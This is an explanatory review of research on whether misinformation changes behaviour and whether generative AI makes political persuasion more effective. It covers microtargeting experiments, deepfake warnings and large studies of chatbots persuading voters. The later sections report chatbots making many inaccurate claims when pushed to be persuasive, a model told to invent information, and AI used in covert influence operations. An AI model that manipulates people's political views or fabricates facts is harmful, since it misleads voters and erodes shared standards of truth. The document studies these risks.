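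Tay and colleagues cite a study showing that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. The study relied on the fact that a cable channel's number varies more or less at random across American localities. Existing mistrust can't easily explain the result, because it did not decide which channel number a town got. But the study measures the effect of everything a channel broadcast, including opinion. Another study found that in Italy, media coverage of the false link between MMR and autism lowered childhood vaccination rates. British rates also fell after the original paper appeared in 1998. *Undark*'s fact-check confirmed this when Mercier and van der Linden disagreed about it. Mercier argued that American rates had held steady through heavy coverage.

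These cases count against the strong form of the symptom view, in which false claims never change what people do. The British case is especially hard to reconcile with that view because a physician wrote the paper and *The Lancet* published it. Parents who believed it were trusting medical authority, so general mistrust is a poor explanation for their refusal. The cases don't show that misinformation usually has this much effect, and a fringe website has far less standing than *The Lancet*. Behaviour may also come before belief. One meta-analysis that the APA panel cites found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted which conspiracy theories they later believed, which fits Mercier's view that people look for reasons to justify what they already do.

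The two sides also agree on a good deal. Van der Linden accepted in the debate that trust and values matter, and that there is real demand for vaccine misinformation. Mercier allowed that false stories play a role "at the margin", and said he did not want everyone fighting misinformation to stop. He objected to ranking it near the top of society's problems. Both were open to doing research together. Scharfbillig and colleagues also partly agree with Mercier in the EU report. They call misinformation a cause, a mediator and a symptom, but write that simply fighting it is "largely to treat symptoms", and they want governments to change how platforms make their money.

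### AI and shared standards of truth

Lewandowsky's side sets out its view of generative AI most directly in *Misinformation as strategy*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026). They call AI both an "amplifier and mitigator" because it speeds up the production and personalization of misleading content but also provides tools for detecting and countering it. They place AI within a larger change "from persuasion to epistemic disruption", in which propagandists increasingly try to make people unsure what is true, or whether anyone can know.

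Lewandowsky and Renée DiResta, his co-author on the review, both worked on the EU report, which illustrates the change with the Iraq war. In 2003 political leaders said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They wanted people to believe it, others could check it, and many of those who had repeated the claim later admitted that it was wrong. In the newer style, which the report calls "shock and chaos", a politician may put out many claims without needing anyone to believe a particular one, as long as the audience gives up on finding a common answer. On this argument, democracy suffers even if nobody changes their mind about any fact, because voters who can't agree on what happened can't easily hold anyone responsible for it.

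Lewandowsky cited the 2020 US election as an example in Economic.bg's *The battle with AI generated content is about to be lost*, an interview published ahead of a January 2026 conference. He said Republicans lost faith in the result only after Donald Trump and his supporters campaigned against it, and that in the end a quarter of them no longer supported a peaceful transfer of power. But Mercier told Borel and Rothschild that Trump's supporters wanted to hear that the election was rigged, and that media outlets supplied what they wanted. Neither explanation depends on AI. The timing supports Lewandowsky's, although losing an election would have made the story more attractive in any case.

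Scharfbillig and colleagues think AI could make the problem worse in two ways. It can produce convincing material in any quantity, and its fluent answers can leave people feeling that they understand a subject when they don't. They mention an audit in which OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made videos advancing false claims in 16 of 20 attempts. The audit shows what the tool would produce on request in 2025, but not whether the videos made viewers less sure of what is real. The report's evidence of a divided public comes mostly from social media, and some of it supports the skeptics' emphasis on demand. Data on 208 million Facebook users suggest that algorithms account for roughly a third of the political segregation in news, and people's own choices for the rest. Scharfbillig and colleagues find little evidence so far that AI has been "a game changer" in elections.

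The skeptics point out that most people still rely on a few familiar news sources, which is a good reason to doubt a general collapse of trust. This is less reassuring when the familiar source is partisan, and Lewandowsky's group worries most about citizens who trust different sources and can't agree on basic facts.

A more specific version of the fear of a destabilized reality is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. This requires only that the public know deepfakes exist, even if no deepfake succeeds, so the low counts from the 2024 elections cannot rule it out. But politicians denied real evidence long before AI. If the skeptics are right that partisanship and existing trust decide who gets away with it, AI gives a politician's supporters a new excuse but persuades few other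 people. That seems likely for a famous politician whom voters have already judged, and less likely for an unknown candidate or a local official.

Warnings about deepfakes could themselves add to the liar's dividend, since people learn from them that any recording might be false. In 2024, Tay and colleagues wrote that public discussion of misinformation can erode people's satisfaction with electoral democracy, which is close to the skeptics' warning about alarm.

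Lewandowsky is more pessimistic than the skeptics about people's ability to protect themselves. He told Economic.bg that the battle to tell AI text from human text "has been lost or is about to be lost". He and Mercier both appeal to evolution but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Mercier thinks humans evolved to check what they are told, but Lewandowsky thinks they evolved to believe one another by default, because neighbours rarely lie about things like which day the rubbish goes out. He thinks this trust leaves them open to manipulators.

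In the same interview, Lewandowsky said that chatbots are very successful at changing people's minds about conspiracy theories through conversation. He meant this as the hopeful side of AI, but it also counts against the view that people with strong prior beliefs are nearly impossible to persuade. He warned that the same systems can write personally tailored misinformation that exploits people's vulnerabilities.

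## Does AI make political messages more persuasive?

The skeptics criticize Lewandowsky's research on AI when they discuss personalized misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* they gave three reasons to doubt that AI would make microtargeting much more effective. AI makes a message cheaper to write but not cheaper to deliver to a particular voter. Microtargeting had shown small and inconsistent effects, partly because many people ignore the ads. And the LLMs of 2023 had no direct information about their users, so they couldn't tailor a message very closely.

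The third reason soon became outdated. Simon and Altay acknowledge in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that by July 2025 ChatGPT and Gemini could remember a user's preferences, and that GPT-4 had guessed people's locations and occupations from their Reddit posts. But they argue that data on voters are incomplete and soon out of date, that targeting more than a few traits adds little, and that campaigns rarely target as precisely as they already can. Most spending on targeted political ads relies on a single criterion, such as gender.

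### Ads matched to personality

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested whether AI could run what they call a "manipulation machine", which tailors ads to people's personalities without human input. They used one trait, openness to experience, which is how much a person looks for novelty rather than preferring what is familiar.

In the first two studies, British participants filled in a personality questionnaire and rated, from 1 to 5, how persuasive they found ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model had scored each ad's text for its appeal to people high in openness. In the other two studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, February 2023) rewrote ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and each participant saw one version of each ad. Simchon and colleagues calculated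 the mismatch between reader and ad as |z(person) − z(ad)|, where z is an openness score in standard deviations from the average.

| Ads | Participants | Change in rating per standard deviation of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 |
| Real Facebook ads, repeated | 804 | −0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | About 800 | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | About 800 | −0.03 |

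These effects are small. In the ChatGPT study, even an ad three standard deviations away from its reader's personality would be rated only about 0.09 points lower. Simchon and colleagues accept this but argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuades another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the ad passes the midpoint of the scale, which can happen without any change in their opinion.

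Simon and Altay object to the ratings themselves. They say that studies relying on such ratings find much larger effects than studies that measure people's attitudes after a message, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. Simchon and colleagues had defended their method with a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions. This correlation doesn't resolve the objection, because someone who already agreed with an ad would score high on both.

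Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured attitudes in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. In July 2023, they had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans on one of four issues. Some people read an argument tailored to as many as nine of their traits, such as age, religion and party. Others read one tailored to the wrong traits, or one written without any personal data. Compared with reading nothing, the correctly tailored argument raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the untargeted one by 6.20. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped, and using more traits made no clear difference.

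In Hackenburg and Margetts's data, the argument tailored to the right traits raised support by 4.83 points, and the one tailored to the wrong traits raised it by 3.12. This gap too could be chance, but on its own it would make targeting look useful, when the untargeted argument did at least as well. Simchon and colleagues compared matched AI ads only with mismatched ones, never with a neutral version, so their studies can't show whether targeted ads beat untargeted ones. The difference they found may come more from poor matches putting people off than from good matches winning them over.

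Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalization. In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or GPT-4. Carrella and colleagues, citing the preprint, report that when GPT-4 had personal information about participants, the odds that they changed their opinion were 81.7 percent higher than with a human opponent. Without that information, the increase was much smaller. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

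### Warnings, false articles and deepfakes

Lewandowsky's group then tested whether a warning could protect people from microtargeting. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. Each person rated five real Facebook ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching ads had a pop-up warning of possible microtargeting. People rated the matching ads without the pop-up 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than the non-matching ads, again on a five-point scale. The warning lowered ratings of matching ads by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

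Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning made no practical difference. That is a little too strong, since the warning removed more than a third of the targeting advantage in the third study. They also counted any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and that threshold is more than half of the targeting advantage in every study.

The follow-up doesn't resolve Simon and Altay's objection, because it also relies on ratings. Carrella and colleagues offer a better defence of ratings, citing research in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as persuasive made them less susceptible to vaping much later. That shows ratings can predict real effects, but not that these political ads had any. One item on their scale was "Overall, I like this ad", and they suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. If so, the scale partly measures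 how well an ad suits its reader rather than whether it changes the reader's mind.

Two other projects from the group tested outright falsehoods. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues (2025) gave people a misleading AI-written article in two experiments with 1,223 participants. The article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. Warning people beforehand to distrust AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the specific claims afterwards worked better, but only combining it with the warning eliminated the influence.

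In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and told some of them in advance that it was fake. Most still relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including many who believed the warning. This resembles the continued-influence effect. But Clark and Lewandowsky couldn't rule out that the way they framed the task encouraged people to use the video. Participants also had little other evidence for judging a stranger's guilt.

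Both projects give reason to doubt that labelling AI content will be enough, but neither shows that an AI-made falsehood influences people more than a comparable one made by hand. Readers found the DCWeekly articles about as persuasive after the switch to AI as before, which suggests that AI may not make falsehoods more persuasive.

### Conversations with chatbots

The strongest evidence against the skeptics comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs between December 2024 and May 2025. The models ranged from small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to the most advanced then available. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after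 the conversation.

The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points, xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

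Personalization made messages only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on personal details too. On average this added 0.43 points, less than a twentieth of the typical effect. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

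*Nature* published a similar experiment by Lin and colleagues in December 2025. In the accompanying article *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, or by nearly 4 according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. About a third of the effect lasted a month. The chatbots persuaded opponents of their candidate more than supporters. Effects were larger, above 10 points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. PsyPost reports that the chatbots were less than half as persuasive without facts and evidence.

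These results don't fully match what either side expected. The skeptics had predicted small effects because persuasion is hard, yet conversations of a few minutes shifted the views of people who disagreed. Lewandowsky's group had worried most about messages that exploit personal vulnerabilities, but personalization mattered least. Mercier's theory of how people judge what they hear fits the results better than the skeptics' forecast does, since he holds that people change their minds when they get good arguments.

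But some of the chatbots' claims were false. Across all conversations in the *Science* study, 81 percent were more accurate than not. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, the share was 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people could check in a nine-minute chat, and nearly 30 percent of them would be inaccurate.

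The false claims didn't add to the persuasion, so they seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. A campaign can therefore benefit from a chatbot without lying, but may still spread misinformation when it tries to make one as persuasive as possible. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots made more false claims when they supported a right-leaning candidate.

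Newer models have made the skeptics' forecast harder to defend. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Their human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

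The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at once. AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and sentence for sentence its arguments may be no better than a good debater's.

A change of opinion may not lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 British adults and models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 in the other. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

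However, the chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This is close to what Mercier would expect, because the chatbots got people to act on views they already held. It is only partly reassuring, since campaigns put great effort into getting their own supporters to act. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the result may not extend to harder decisions such as whether to vaccinate a child.

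### Attention outside the laboratory

The skeptics' best remaining argument is that researchers paid participants to engage with the AI, while voters have other things to do and may close the chat or never open it. The researchers largely agree, and *Levers* calls attention a critical bottleneck, although its participants stayed for seven exchanges on average when two were enough to get paid. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

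*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) offers the skeptics more support. In an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Vargiu and Nai estimate that real political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. If a chatbot does no better than an ad when researchers pay people to attend to both, its effect may shrink as much as the ad's does outside the laboratory.

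A chatbot's effect on the average voter depends heavily on how many people use it. If a campaign's chatbot moves everyone it talks to by 10 points on an opinion scale, but only 1 voter in 100 talks to it, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. If 40 percent of the effect lasts a month, that shift falls to 0.04 points. If an assistant that 7 voters in 100 already used for news had the same effect on its users, the average voter would move by 0.7 points at first and 0.28 after a month. Only some of these shifts in opinion would change votes.

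Simon and Altay cite the 2025 *Digital News Report*, a survey of over 92,000 people in 46 markets, in which 7 percent said they used generative AI to get news. A six-country survey a year earlier put the share at 5 percent. The surveys cover different countries, so the growth is uncertain, but Simon and Altay expect the number to rise. People who don't think of a chatbot as a news source may still discuss politics with it.

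Simon and Altay accept that chatbots often get election facts wrong and usually give one answer where a search engine offers several. They argue that friends and relatives make mistakes too, and that people cope. But friends make different mistakes, which others can correct, while a popular chatbot may repeat the same mistake to millions of people. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that chatbots could do more harm if they displace better news sources, though they think LLMs are probably more accurate on average than some of the sources people now use.

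Chatbots' memory weakens the skeptics' 2023 argument less than it seems to. In the *Science* experiments, giving models the kind of information that memory would provide hardly made them more persuasive. Memory could matter more by making people return to a chatbot and trust it. The skeptics addressed this possibility only in a footnote in 2023, where they called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These conversations fall short of relationships, but they let chatbots reach people who never asked for a political discussion.

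In 2025 Simon and Altay responded to the relationship argument. They doubt that close bonds with AI will become common, and note that people who form them still know they are talking to a machine. Their main comparison is with romantic partners, who seldom change each other's politics much, so they see little reason to expect a chatbot to do so. But couples tend to agree about politics from the start, which leaves less to change, and few people set out to convert their partner with a stream of evidence. The comparison tells us more about an ordinary AI companion, which Simon and Altay expect to adopt its user's views, than about a chatbot instructed to persuade.

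The company that runs a chatbot is best placed to give it such instructions. As of July 2025, Simon and Altay knew of no AI company that had announced plans to let political parties deliver targeted messages through its chatbot. They can't rule out a company slanting its own system, but they expect people would notice and object to all but the subtlest attempts. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that gives this view some support. ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. But this protects people only if they notice the bias, which would be hard if a chatbot gave them mostly accurate facts and left out those that favoured the other side.
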